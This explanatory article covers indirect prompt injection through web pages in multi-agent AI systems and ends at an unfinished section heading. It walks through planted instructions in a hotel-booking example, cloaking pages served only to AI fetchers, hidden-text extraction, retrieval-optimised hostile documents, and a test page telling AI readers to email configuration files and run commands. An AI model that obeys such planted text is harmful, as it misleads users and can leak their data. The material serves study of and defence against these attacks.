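# Prompt injection through retrieved web content in multi-agent AI systems

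## Agents, web search and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker gets text into the model's input that works as an instruction, although the developer or user meant the input only as material to translate, summarise or compare. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to carry out a task. These tools may let an agent search the web, send email, run code or spend money. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) write in *The Devil is in the Context* that injection through outside content is widely ranked as the foremost security threat to agents.

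Many systems now divide one task among several agents, only some of which can access the live web. In these systems, text from a hostile or mistaken page can affect agents that never opened it. How that can happen depends on what a language model receives as input.

### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The sequence it has at each step is its context. In a working product, the context includes the user's question, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation, any documents, and often the model's own intermediate reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the model receives all of this as a single continuous stream.

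Developers divide the stream with role tags, short markers that show where a passage comes from and how much authority it has. The user tag marks outside text that the model should respond to. The tool tag marks outside content that the model should take into account but never obey. However, the tags are also tokens in the same stream, and a passage under the tool tag can still influence the next token. It has to, because a search result that couldn't affect the answer would be useless. Ye and colleagues found that models often infer a passage's source from its style, even when the tag shows a different source.

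### From a web page to another agent's input

Suppose a user asks a system of four agents to choose and book a hotel for a conference. A planner divides the task and assigns each part to an agent. A searching agent can search the web and read the pages it finds. An analyst compares the offers, and a payment agent can charge the user's card. Only the searching agent has web access. The others rely on their training, which does not include next month's room rates, and on messages from other agents.

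When the searching agent needs information, it writes a short piece of text in an agreed format that names the search tool and gives a query. An ordinary program around the model, not the model itself, runs the search, fetches the hotel pages and pastes their text into the agent's context under the tool tag. Part of the model's input therefore comes from the people who wrote those pages. The model then continues from this longer context, either with another search or with a finished report.

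*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts agents with a plain language model, which takes one input and returns one output, so filters on the input and output cover it. An agent keeps information from turn to turn, pursues a plan of several steps, operates tools and exchanges messages with other agents. In the hotel case, a filter on the user's request would detect no problem, because the request is harmless and the risky text arrives later through the search tool.

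Messages between agents travel by the same route. The planner is the orchestrator, the agent that divides the task, calls the other agents and acts on their reports. It writes a message asking for hotels near the venue, with prices for the conference dates. The surrounding program places that message in the context of the searching agent, a sub-agent that does one part of the task and reports back. The program then copies the finished report into the planner's context. In the simplest design, the planner never sees the pages, so it cannot recover what the searching agent left out, and it receives any claim taken from a page as a statement from the searching agent.

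Many systems share more than the final reports. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes three arrangements, and in all of them each agent sees part of the history of what the others reasoned and did. The paper divides the shared information into data and metadata. Data is the content that agents produce, such as a list of hotels with prices. Metadata is operational information, such as status reports, error messages and progress updates. A note that a hotel's website failed to load is metadata. An orchestrator uses both to decide what happens next, so a false status report can do damage even when the data is sound.

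### Three arrangements of agents

Triedman and colleagues model a multi-agent system as a directed graph. Each node is an agent, and an arrow from one agent to another means that the first can pass something to the second. A designer must decide which agents can communicate and how the system selects the next agent to act.

The simplest arrangement is a fixed order, or round robin. The designer sets the sequence when the system starts, and the agents take turns in a cycle. In the hotel example, the searching agent would always go first, then the analyst, then the payment agent, whatever the search returned. Retrieved text, meaning outside text that a search or fetch tool places in an agent's context, can change what an agent does on its turn but not which agent goes next. The drawback is that the order cannot adapt, so the analyst takes its turn even if the search fails.

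A central orchestrator removes that rigidity. In this hub-and-spoke design, the orchestrator can choose any of the other agents after each step, based on the latest reports, so the same request can take a different course on different days. If one hotel's website is down, the orchestrator can send the searching agent to another source or ask the analyst to proceed with two offers instead of three. But this flexibility also lets a report influence which agent acts next and on what. Attackers can exploit this to redirect the whole system, which is known as control-flow hijacking.

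More elaborate systems give the central orchestrator a shared task record outside its own stream of text. Triedman and colleagues cite Magentic-One, a 2024 system that repeatedly checks the work against a task ledger to keep the agents on course. In the hotel example, the ledger might hold the dates, the budget, the shortlist and the steps already completed. This helps with long tasks, in which an agent may lose track of the original request. But if a wrong price enters the ledger, the orchestrator may see it at every later step.

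AutoGen, an open-source framework from Microsoft, offers all three designs, so a developer can run the same agents in a fixed order, under an orchestrator without a ledger, or under Magentic-One. Commercial products also use the central design. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gained agent teams, in which a lead agent delegates to several teammates that research, debug and build in parallel while coordinating with one another.

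### Direct and indirect injection

The name "prompt injection" became established in September 2022, after Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that developers were building into their own products. Goodside prompted the model to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the task and output a joke phrase, and the model followed it. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such instructions.

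A day later, Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. (The phrase had already appeared in a tweet that May, and the company Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI the same month.) In SQL injection, a carelessly written program builds a database command by joining strings of text, one of which comes from a visitor. A visitor who types part of a command can make the database run it. Developers were assembling prompts for GPT-3 in the same way, by joining their own instructions to whatever the user typed.

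A program can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model with separate inputs for instructions and data. By April 2023 he considered this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that this is because a language model does not distinguish between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. It concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

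In Goodside's experiments and most early discussion, the attacker was the person typing. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which someone places instructions in material that a system is likely to retrieve. This lets attackers reach other people's systems without any access to them. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools. When a user opened Bing Chat beside a web page, instructions on that page could affect the model even if the user could not see them. The paper compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's code.

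Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, formalize the current definition by writing a model's context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is a set of data segments. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d strictly as data. An attacker adds a text x, designed to make the model treat it as a high-authority instruction. The injection is direct if x is in the user's message and indirect if it is in a data segment. The attack succeeds when the response meets the attacker's objective and thereby violates the rules in s or the user's original intent. The attacker looks for the x that maximizes the probability of success. Experiments estimate this probability with the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal was achieved.

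For multi-agent systems, it is important that Damianakis and Psounis include sub-agents' responses in d, alongside web pages, retrieved documents and tool outputs. They also summarise several vendors' documents on how much authority each part of the context should carry. The hard rules of the company that trained the model rank highest, followed by the platform's system prompt, the developer's prompt and the user's message. Web pages and messages from sub-agents have no authority. This ranking is not a standard, and practice is less uniform. Chang and colleagues note that a message from another agent may count as trusted or untrusted, depending on the receiving system's policy.

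The ranking is also harder to apply to a sub-agent's report than to a web page, because a planner needs its sub-agents' reports to do its job. It has to choose a hotel based on the searching agent's report, for example, but it should not follow instructions in that report.

### A false price and a planted passage

Two versions of the hotel page show the difference between being misled and being instructed. In one, the page lists a room at 140 euros a night, but the hotel charges 210. The searching agent reports the listed price correctly, the analyst ranks the hotel first because it looks cheapest, and the planner has the payment agent book it. No agent has obeyed a stranger or departed from the user's request. This is misinformation, meaning false content that misleads an agent without instructing it. The agents act the same way whether the hotel planted the price as bait or someone forgot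 to update the page.

In the other version the prices are correct, but the page includes instructions for AI readers to book this hotel without considering any other. If the searching agent follows them and leaves the competing hotels out of its report, that is an indirect prompt injection, because the page's author has directed the agent's behaviour without having any authority over it.

An agent that separated data from instructions perfectly would be safe from the planted passage, and could even mention it in its report as a reason to distrust the hotel. The false price would still mislead the agent, because it would correctly treat the price as data, and the data is wrong. The remedy for that is to check the price against another source. A defence against injected instructions may therefore do nothing against misinformation.

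The attacker's aim does not distinguish prompt injection from false information. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a collected series of posts, quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who wrote that an injection may serve merely to "bias the agent's opinion while shopping". A hotel could do this with a hidden instruction or with invented reviews, but only the instruction would be an injection. An injection can also become ordinary false information as it passes between agents. If a planted passage gets the searching agent to report that every other hotel is full, that agent has followed an injected instruction, but the planner receives only a false statement from the searching agent.

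Either harm can occur without an attacker. Greshake and colleagues mention an early incident in which search chatbots cited one another's errors without any adversarial prompting. Willison describes a chatbot that accidentally followed an instruction in retrieved text. It answered questions from the documentation of one of Willison's programs, and when asked about the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a gerbil. Its search had retrieved release notes containing a sample command that told a model to play that part. Not every instruction on a page is an injection, since users sometimes want an agent to follow a page's instructions.

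### Jailbreaking

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon. Triedman and colleagues describe the user as the attacker in jailbreaking and as the victim when a system reads a malicious page. In the hotel case, the user wants an honest comparison and pays for the result.

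The attacker's identity does not always distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, because in direct prompt injection, too, the attacker acts as the user. In September 2022, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot, built on GPT-3, that replied to posts about remote work, and Twitter users promptly got it to issue absurd threats. Damianakis and Psounis therefore distinguish the two attacks by what they target. A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training, while an injection overrides instructions from an application or a user, and so requires such instructions to exist. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection and not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the shop's rules.

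Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap in practice. Willison explained in March 2024 that many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so an injection that overrides the prompt can serve as a jailbreak. He still thought the distinction worth defending, partly because vendors were selling "prompt injection" detectors that they might have trained on jailbreaks. Such a detector may recognise a request for a napalm recipe but may well miss an email that asks an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address, because the wording is harmless in itself and the harm depends on who is asking.

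## What a system knows when only some agents can search

In the hotel system, only the searching agent reads current web pages, but the planner chooses the hotel. Designers may leave the other agents without search to save money, to keep their contexts short or to limit what a hostile page can do. The planner then needs facts for the booking that only the searching agent has.

### Facts held, pooled and used

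An agent can draw on its context and on its parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training. Suppose the searching agent reads on the transport company's site that the tram to the conference venue will not run that week. The planner knows from the user's request that the user cannot walk far. The cheapest hotel is on the tram line, two kilometres from the venue. Neither agent can tell that this hotel is unsuitable, because the searching agent received only a request for hotels and prices, and the planner has never seen the transport company's page.

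Anyone with both facts could work it out. Logicians say a group has distributed knowledge of a conclusion when it follows from what the members know together, even if no single member knows it. This helps the user only if one agent has both facts in its context before the payment agent charges the card. If the searching agent's report lists three hotels with prices but leaves out the tram, the planner books the cheapest one, even though the agents together had the information needed to avoid the mistake.

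A fact can also reach the other agents and still not affect the answer. Suppose the report does mention the closure. The analyst's training data include years of pages describing a tram every ten minutes, so it may tell the planner that the tram runs daily, which is plausible because it used to be true. The planner then has two conflicting statements and no page to check them against.

Such gaps can exceed a year. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) give the training cutoffs of three models: January 2025 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, March 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. They asked the models to forecast events settled as late as June 2026, 17 months after the earliest cutoff.

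### What a report leaves out

In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured how much information is lost when one model reads a long document and summarizes it for a given question, and a second model answers from the summary alone. In the main tests, the documents came from fixed collections, such as synthetic patient records and company filings, rather than live search results.

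Of the summaries that failed, 36.3% contained a wrong answer, 33.3% contained no answer, and 30.4% left out details that the answer required. Nearly two thirds of the failures were therefore omissions, which can be hard for the second model to catch. A planner can notice that a price is missing, but it can't notice a missing tram closure if it never asked about trams.

The summariser's size mattered more than the answering model's. On the patient records, using a summariser of 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the answering model from 70 billion to 405 billion added at most 12%. He and colleagues also estimated the mutual information I(X; Z | Q) between a document X and its summary Z, given the question Q, which is high when the summary is much more probable given its own document than given the others in the collection. Larger summarisers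 scored higher on this measure and wrote shorter summaries. The summarisers were small open models, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often a leading model of 2026 would drop a fact.

Some information is lost when an agent puts its reasoning into text. Tang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory*, point out that a model may weigh several lines of reasoning, right and wrong, but puts only one into its message. If that one is wrong, the receiving agent cannot recover the others. To test this, they divided six retrieved documents between two agents, who had to question each other for up to five rounds. They added a record of the sender's internal states to the text, a method that only works when both agents run on the same model.

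### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a commercial product that searches the live web and divides knowledge in this way. A lead agent analyses the user's question, saves a plan to an external memory and creates sub-agents, typically three to five at a time. Each sub-agent searches the web or the user's connected files, judges the results, searches again and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and either creates more sub-agents or ends the research. A citation agent then receives the documents and draft report and finds the passage that supports each claim.

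The sub-agents do most of the searching, but the lead agent may also be able to search. It can do quick initial investigation itself but should leave extensive tool calls to the sub-agents, according to the prompt that Anthropic published for it, which Willison (2025) quotes. The lead agent therefore depends on the sub-agents' reports for most of what it knows about the web. The citation agent receives the documents, but its task is to attach sources to the claims in the report, not to add facts that the sub-agents left out.

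On an internal test of research questions, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by splitting up the list, while the single agent searched one company at a time and failed.

According to Anthropic, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens to read and reason, and the comparison does not show how a single agent would perform with the same number. Anthropic says multi-agent systems succeed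 mainly because they use enough tokens.

The post also reports communication failures. Early versions of the lead agent gave short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One sub-agent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Only the lead agent had information about what the user wanted. At the time, the lead agent also had to wait for each group of sub-agents to finish and could not redirect them, and the sub-agents could not coordinate with one another. One sub-agent's finding could change the others' searches only in the next round, and only if it appeared in that sub-agent's report.

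### Debate on identical information

To test whether dividing knowledge among agents helps in itself, researchers have to control what each agent knows, and they mostly do so by using fixed documents or none. For the baseline case in which every agent has the same information, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proved that, under a simple model of how agents revise their answers, debate does not raise their expected accuracy.

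In their model, each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer. It gives an answer at random, with probabilities that on average match the weights. It then sees the other agents' answers and adds one to an answer's weight each time an agent chose it. The agent's confidence p is the weight of the correct answer divided by the sum of all weights. The theorem states that if the agents it listens to are on average exactly as confident in the correct answer as it is, then

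E[pₜ | round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁

In words, the expected confidence after the next round equals the present confidence. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

If five agents each give weight 6 to the correct answer and 4 to the wrong ones, p is 0.6. Each agent then sees five answers, including its own, of which three are correct on average. This brings the weights to 9 and 6 and leaves p at 9/15, or 0.6. In a given round, p rises to 11/15, or 0.73, if all five answers are correct, and falls to 7/15, or 0.47, if only one is. Averaged over all possible rounds, p stays at 0.6.

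Voting works differently, because a majority can be right more often than any of its members. Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on seven tests without retrieval. A single agent averaged 72.1%, and a majority vote of five agents without debate reached 76.9%. When the agents debated before voting, each seeing all the others' answers, they averaged 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. Debate did slightly better than voting on a few tests, including one on medicine.

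The proof assumes that each message from another agent counts only as a vote, so an agent cannot tell the others that the tram is closed. An agent that has read something the others have not could in principle do more than vote, and several later systems try to make use of this.

### InfoDelphi: shared and private documents

InfoDelphi, the forecasting system in the paper by Li, Tao and colleagues, is designed to give its agents different documents. It answers yes-or-no questions about future events, such as those traded on the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, the researchers searched the web once, kept up to 20 documents from before the outcome and froze the collection, so the agents had no live search.

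By default, InfoDelphi uses three agents. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question, gives the top half to every agent, and hands out the rest one at a time in rotation, so each agent also has a few documents the others don't. Each agent writes a probability and an argument that cites its documents. InfoDelphi then passes the arguments to the other agents, with the full text of every cited document, but withholds the probabilities. After a second round, it averages the forecasts and pulls the average toward 0.30, because the models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

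The reasoning behind the split concerns errors. Averaging reduces error only when the agents are wrong in different ways. Li, Tao and colleagues write the error of agent i as ρ times an error from the shared documents plus (1 − ρ) times an error from its private ones. The correlation between the errors of two agents i and j is then

Corr(eᵢ, eⱼ) = ρ²V / (ρ²V + (1 − ρ)²W)

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the two agents' errors, ρ is the public share of the documents, from 0 to 1, V is the variance of the error from the shared documents, and W is the variance of the error from an agent's private documents. The formula assumes that W is the same for all agents, that private errors are independent of one another and that they are independent of the shared error. With V and W both set to 1, it gives these values:

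| Public share ρ | ρ²V | (1 − ρ)²W | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the three agents' errors have a correlation of 1, all three make the same error, so their average is no better than one forecast. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging three equally reliable forecasts removes a third of the error variance.

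Real agents don't meet these assumptions. Their private errors are not independent, because the agents run on the same model and documents about one question tend to resemble each other. The public share of the collection also understates how much of their reading the agents share. With half of 20 documents public, each agent reads ten shared documents and three or four private ones, so about three quarters of its reading is shared. A more detailed version of the model in the paper's appendix therefore puts the correlation at 0.75 instead of 0.5.

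The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. A lower score is better. InfoDelphi scored 0.1575 on 250 Polymarket questions and 0.2006 on 231 questions from another test, FutureX. The best competing method on both, a standard debate in which all agents read everything, scored 0.1815 and 0.2433, so InfoDelphi's scores were 13.2% and 17.6% lower.

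Part of this improvement comes from the final adjustment, which pulls forecasts toward 0.30, rather than from the documents. Without that adjustment, the improvement is about 9% on each test. With the same adjustment applied to the standard debate, InfoDelphi still had the lower score, but the difference was no longer statistically significant on either test.

They also removed one component at a time on the Polymarket questions, leaving out the final adjustment:

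| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.1647 |
| Random division of documents | 0.1665 |
| Agents exchange only numbers | 0.1687 |
| No exchange between agents | 0.1698 |
| All agents read all documents | 0.1815 |

Only the last change made a significant difference, but that version also let the agents see each other's probabilities. When all agents read everything but exchanged only arguments, the score was 0.1649, almost the same as with private documents. On these questions, hiding the probabilities helped about as much as dividing the documents. On FutureX, dividing the documents helped on its own, with a score of 0.2212 compared with 0.2426 when they were not divided.

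The formula is also a poor guide to how much to share. It predicts very different correlations for public shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but the measured scores did not differ significantly. Li, Tao and colleagues attribute this to agents exchanging cited documents, which spreads private evidence to everyone whatever the initial split. On this account, what matters is that at least one agent reads a document independently before the group discusses it.

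One question in the experiment shows the benefit. It asked whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by November 30, 2025. Two agents put the probability at 97% because they had read coverage of the summit in Alaska that August. The third answered 3% because its documents described the summit as a past event and mentioned no new meeting. After the exchange, the other two checked the dates and lowered their estimates to 7% and 8%. No meeting took place by the deadline.

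Another question asked whether Starbucks would say "comparable sales" on an earnings call. All three agents had documents with the longer phrase "comparable store sales", mistook it for a match and kept their estimates above 90%, but the correct answer was no. Dividing documents among agents cannot help when all the documents mislead in the same way. The channel that agents use to share corrections can also spread one agent's false information to the others.

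### One debater with documents and one without

In the hotel system, the analyst has no documents, only its training. Debate-Augmented RAG comes closer to that situation. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages relevant to a question and places them in the model's context. *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two debates to this process. In one, agents argue about whether the search queries are good enough. In the other, one debater answers from the retrieved passages and an opponent answers using only its training. They read and revise each other's answers for up to three rounds, and a judge chooses between the final versions.

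Hu and colleagues tested the idea that agents with the same passages may simply accept them, while an opponent who has not read them has a reason to object. When they gave both debaters the passages, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 28.8% to 22.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, and from 60.8% to 57.4% on TriviaQA. On the other four tests, it fell by about two points or less.

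The opponent's memory was most useful when retrieval had failed. On 2WikiMultihopQA questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, the answer debate raised the share of exact matches from 7.1% to 19.2%. When retrieval works well, the opponent can lower the score. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, plain retrieval without debate scored 38.2% and the full method 36.8%. The two tied on TriviaQA. Hu and colleagues attribute this to excessive debate, which can lead agents away from a simple question.

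In one example, two debaters had to say whom the character Fez marries in the television series *That '70s Show*. The debater with the passages had one that named the right person, Laurie Forman, but answered with a girlfriend mentioned in another passage. The opponent, answering from memory, named a third woman. This wrong answer prompted the first debater to check the passages again, and it found the marriage there.

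The experiment does not show what happens when a current page contradicts an outdated memory. Its passages came from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and its model, Llama-3.1-8B, was released in 2024. The debater without documents may therefore have had more recent information, the reverse of the hotel case.

### Facts that agents never mention

InfoDelphi's program passes on every document an agent cites. Many other systems rely on the agents to bring up what matters, and results from HiddenBench, a set of 65 decision tasks, suggest that they often fail to. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) bases these tasks on the hidden profile, an experiment that social psychologists have used since 1985 to study human groups. All members receive some common facts, which favour a wrong option. Each also receives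 facts that no one else has, and these together reveal the right option. Nobody knows that the others have different information.

In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a town. The facts they all share make West City look like a good choice because its hotels are ready with supplies. One agent also knows that the river's level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two agents hold the facts that rule out the tunnel to East Town, which leaves North Hill. So the group has distributed knowledge of the right answer before any agent speaks.

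Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, agents chose correctly in 30.1% of cases after discussing the task, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in discussion, at 67.1%. Versions of GPT-5 did well alone with all the facts but poorly in groups. People have the same problem to a lesser degree. On three of the tasks, human participants were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% with full information.

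Further tests showed that the groups failed because agents did not share all their facts, rather than because they reasoned poorly about what they heard. On 18 tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 3.7% of the time and groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 17.3%. When Li, Naito and Shirado forced every agent to disclose all its facts in the first round, accuracy rose to 92.6% and 98.2%. Instructing agents to share all information was less effective. In a separate test of GPT-4.1 on three tasks, this instruction produced 46.7% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for an agent that had all the information from the start. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which improved accuracy by 35 percentage points among three agents but by less than one point among seven, though these sizes were each tested on only a few tasks.

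These results seem to contradict InfoDelphi, in which private documents helped or at least did no harm, but agents share facts differently in the two experiments. InfoDelphi requires agents to cite documents and copies the cited ones to everyone, which resembles forced disclosure. HiddenBench lets agents choose what to share, and the facts it gives to every agent are selected to mislead. A system in which only one agent can search is closer to HiddenBench in how facts are shared, because the searching agent decides what to report and may not realise that the planner lacks the rest. HiddenBench uses short written facts and no search, so it is unknown how often the omitted facts would change the decision on real web tasks.

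Newer models have not closed the gap on their own. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 43.1% on HiddenBench after agents spoke in a fixed order and 95.4% when they had all the facts. *Consilience* adds a controller that tracks how much the agents disagree and whether recent messages contained anything new. The controller decides who speaks next and whether to ask for a challenge, a clarification or an unshared fact, and it directs requests for facts to the agent that has spoken least. With it, average accuracy over 12 models rose from 26% to 83%. The controller never supplies answers or facts, but it requires additional model calls to try out possible next steps before choosing one.

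Dividing information among agents that talk to each other sometimes works better than putting it all in one context. Babu and colleagues also generated group travel-planning tasks, again with fixed facts. On these, agents that each held part of the information and spoke in a fixed order averaged 49.8%, while agents that had all of it but did not talk averaged 36.6%.

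## How hostile web text reaches a searching agent

In the hotel system, current information enters only through the searching agent, and hostile text must enter the same way. A planted passage has no effect until it is in an agent's context. For that to happen, a search engine must index the page and rank it near the top for the agent's query. A program must then fetch the page, extract its text and insert the part that contains the passage into the context. For any one question, nearly every page on the web is excluded at one of these steps.

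### Indexing and ranking

A search engine answers queries from an index, a stored record of pages that its crawler has visited. Crawlers find new pages by following links from pages they have already visited and by reading lists of addresses that sites publish. A page that no other page links to may stay out of the index for a long time, and an agent that relies on search won't find it during that time. The agent can still reach the page if the user supplies the address.

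For each query, the search engine returns a ranked list, and an agent typically opens only a few of the results. The agent, not the user, words the query, so someone who plants text for a particular question has to guess what the agent will type. Site owners have long filled pages with popular search terms to try to improve their ranking, and attackers who target agents do the same.

### One address, two pages

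After the agent chooses a result, the program around the model requests the page from the site's server. Many fetch tools identify themselves in the request. Willison (2025) found that Claude's fetch tool includes the name "Claude-User", so a server can tell the agent from a person and send each a different page.

A server can show a hostile page only to AI agents, so a user who opened the page to check an agent's answer would find nothing wrong with it. In a demonstration that Willison (2026) describes, researchers used this technique against Claude's fetch tool and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability by stopping the tool from following links that it finds in fetched pages. *The file nobody watches* (webhosting.today, 2026) lists two earlier demonstrations. In August 2025 the software company JFrog published a related technique, and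 that October the company SPLX served AI crawlers invented content, which they repeated as fact.

The server's reply also begins with headers, lines of technical information such as the file type and date, which browsers do not display. Some fetch tools discard the headers, and others pass them to the model. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security company Signals Corps, tested Claude models in Claude Code and found that everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was up, brought headers into the models' context.

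Hostile text can also fail to reach an agent because no agent requests it. Some sites publish a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for AI readers. Common Crawl, which publishes a large archive of the public web, cites a study of 137,210 domains by the search-marketing company Ahrefs. The study found that 28% of the domains had the file and that 97% of those files had never received a request, so an instruction in one would almost always go unread.

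### Extracting the text

A web page arrives as HTML, which mixes the words on the page with markup that describes its structure and appearance. A browser uses the markup to decide what to display, where and in what colour. A typical text extractor ignores appearance and keeps the words, so it can pick up passages that no visitor sees. It can also miss visible content. For example, if a hotel's page loads its prices with a script, a tool that does not run scripts gets a page without prices.

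*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test of this step, run in September 2026 on a multi-agent home system. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections that gave the price of a subscription as £52. The page also contained six instructions telling AI readers to describe the subscription as free, email Saxton's configuration files to an outsider, launch a second agent, run a command, and add a file and a task to the system.

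The extractor kept four of the six injected instructions and passed them to the model as ordinary page text. One was in a block that browsers do not display, one was in white text on a white background, one was in a one-pixel element, and one was in a note addressed to AI assistants that human visitors could also see. The extractor dropped the other two, which were in a comment in the page's code and in the description attached to an image, because neither counts as text on the page.

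Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, once through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the system gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. The test covered only one page on one person's system, and Saxton expects that different wording could change the result. The extraction finding probably applies more widely, because hidden text had passed through every extractor Saxton tried earlier.

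### Inserting it into the context

The program finally places the text in the agent's context under the tool tag. A long page may not fit, so programs often cut it, select passages from it or have another model summarise it. This can remove a planted passage, but it can also remove useful information such as the hotel's cancellation terms.

The form of the text also affects whether a model can process it. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, asked 13 models to summarise 100 real pages with planted instructions, giving them each page in four forms. When the models received the server's complete reply, including headers and markup, 25.8% of the runs failed because the input was too long for some models. With plain text, 0.7% failed.

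Developers have a practical reason to extract plain text from web pages, but extraction removes the signs that a passage was hidden. For example, white text on a white background looks suspicious in the HTML, but once extracted it looks like any other text. Models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 1.1% of runs with HTML.

### Planted text in search results

Many experiments on prompt injection skip the ranking step, for example by placing the hostile text in the user's latest email and then having the user ask about that email. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested whether hostile text would appear in search results for ordinary questions. They used 11 public test collections, ranging from about 26,000 scientific documents to 8.8 million passages. From each collection they took 100 questions, planted one hostile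 document per question and checked whether it appeared among the first five results.

The retrieval systems in the study rank documents by similarity of meaning. An embedding model E turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The score of a document d for a question q is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

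sim(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

A planted document m appears among the first five results if its similarity to the query, sim(q, m), exceeds s₅(q), the score of the fifth-best genuine document. The number of lower-scoring documents does not affect this threshold.

Ordinary hostile text never reached the first five results in any collection. It scored low because it was about what the model should do, while the questions were about subjects such as medicine or finance. Text that the researchers had optimised for retrieval nearly always reached the first five in seven of the collections. In two harder ones, MS MARCO and ArguAna, longer versions of the optimised text typically succeeded more than 80% of the time. Optimising text for one question cost about 21 cents with OpenAI's embedding model.

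Planted text got into the results more often when the genuine documents answered the question less well, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, s₅ averaged 0.75 for questions where the planted text got in and 0.82 where it did not. Planted text should therefore be less likely to get in for a question about hotels in central Paris, which many pages answer well, than for one about a small venue that few people have written about.

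These were fixed collections searched by text similarity, whereas a commercial web search engine can also take account of exact words, links and a site's reputation. Chang, Bao and colleagues did not test systems that combine similarity with keyword search or that re-rank the first results with a second model, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. The attacker also needs a good guess at which embedding model the target uses. Text optimised for a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family reached the first five results only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's model.

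The finding that ordinary hostile text was never retrieved may not hold on the web, because the planted document in the experiment contained only the attack. A web page can contain both a hostile instruction and the answer to the question. For example, a search for hotels near the venue may return a hotel's page because it lists rooms and prices, and the agent then receives the instruction too. Systems that index pages in short pieces offer some protection, because they may retrieve the piece with the prices but not the one with the instruction.

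### From a retrieved email to running code

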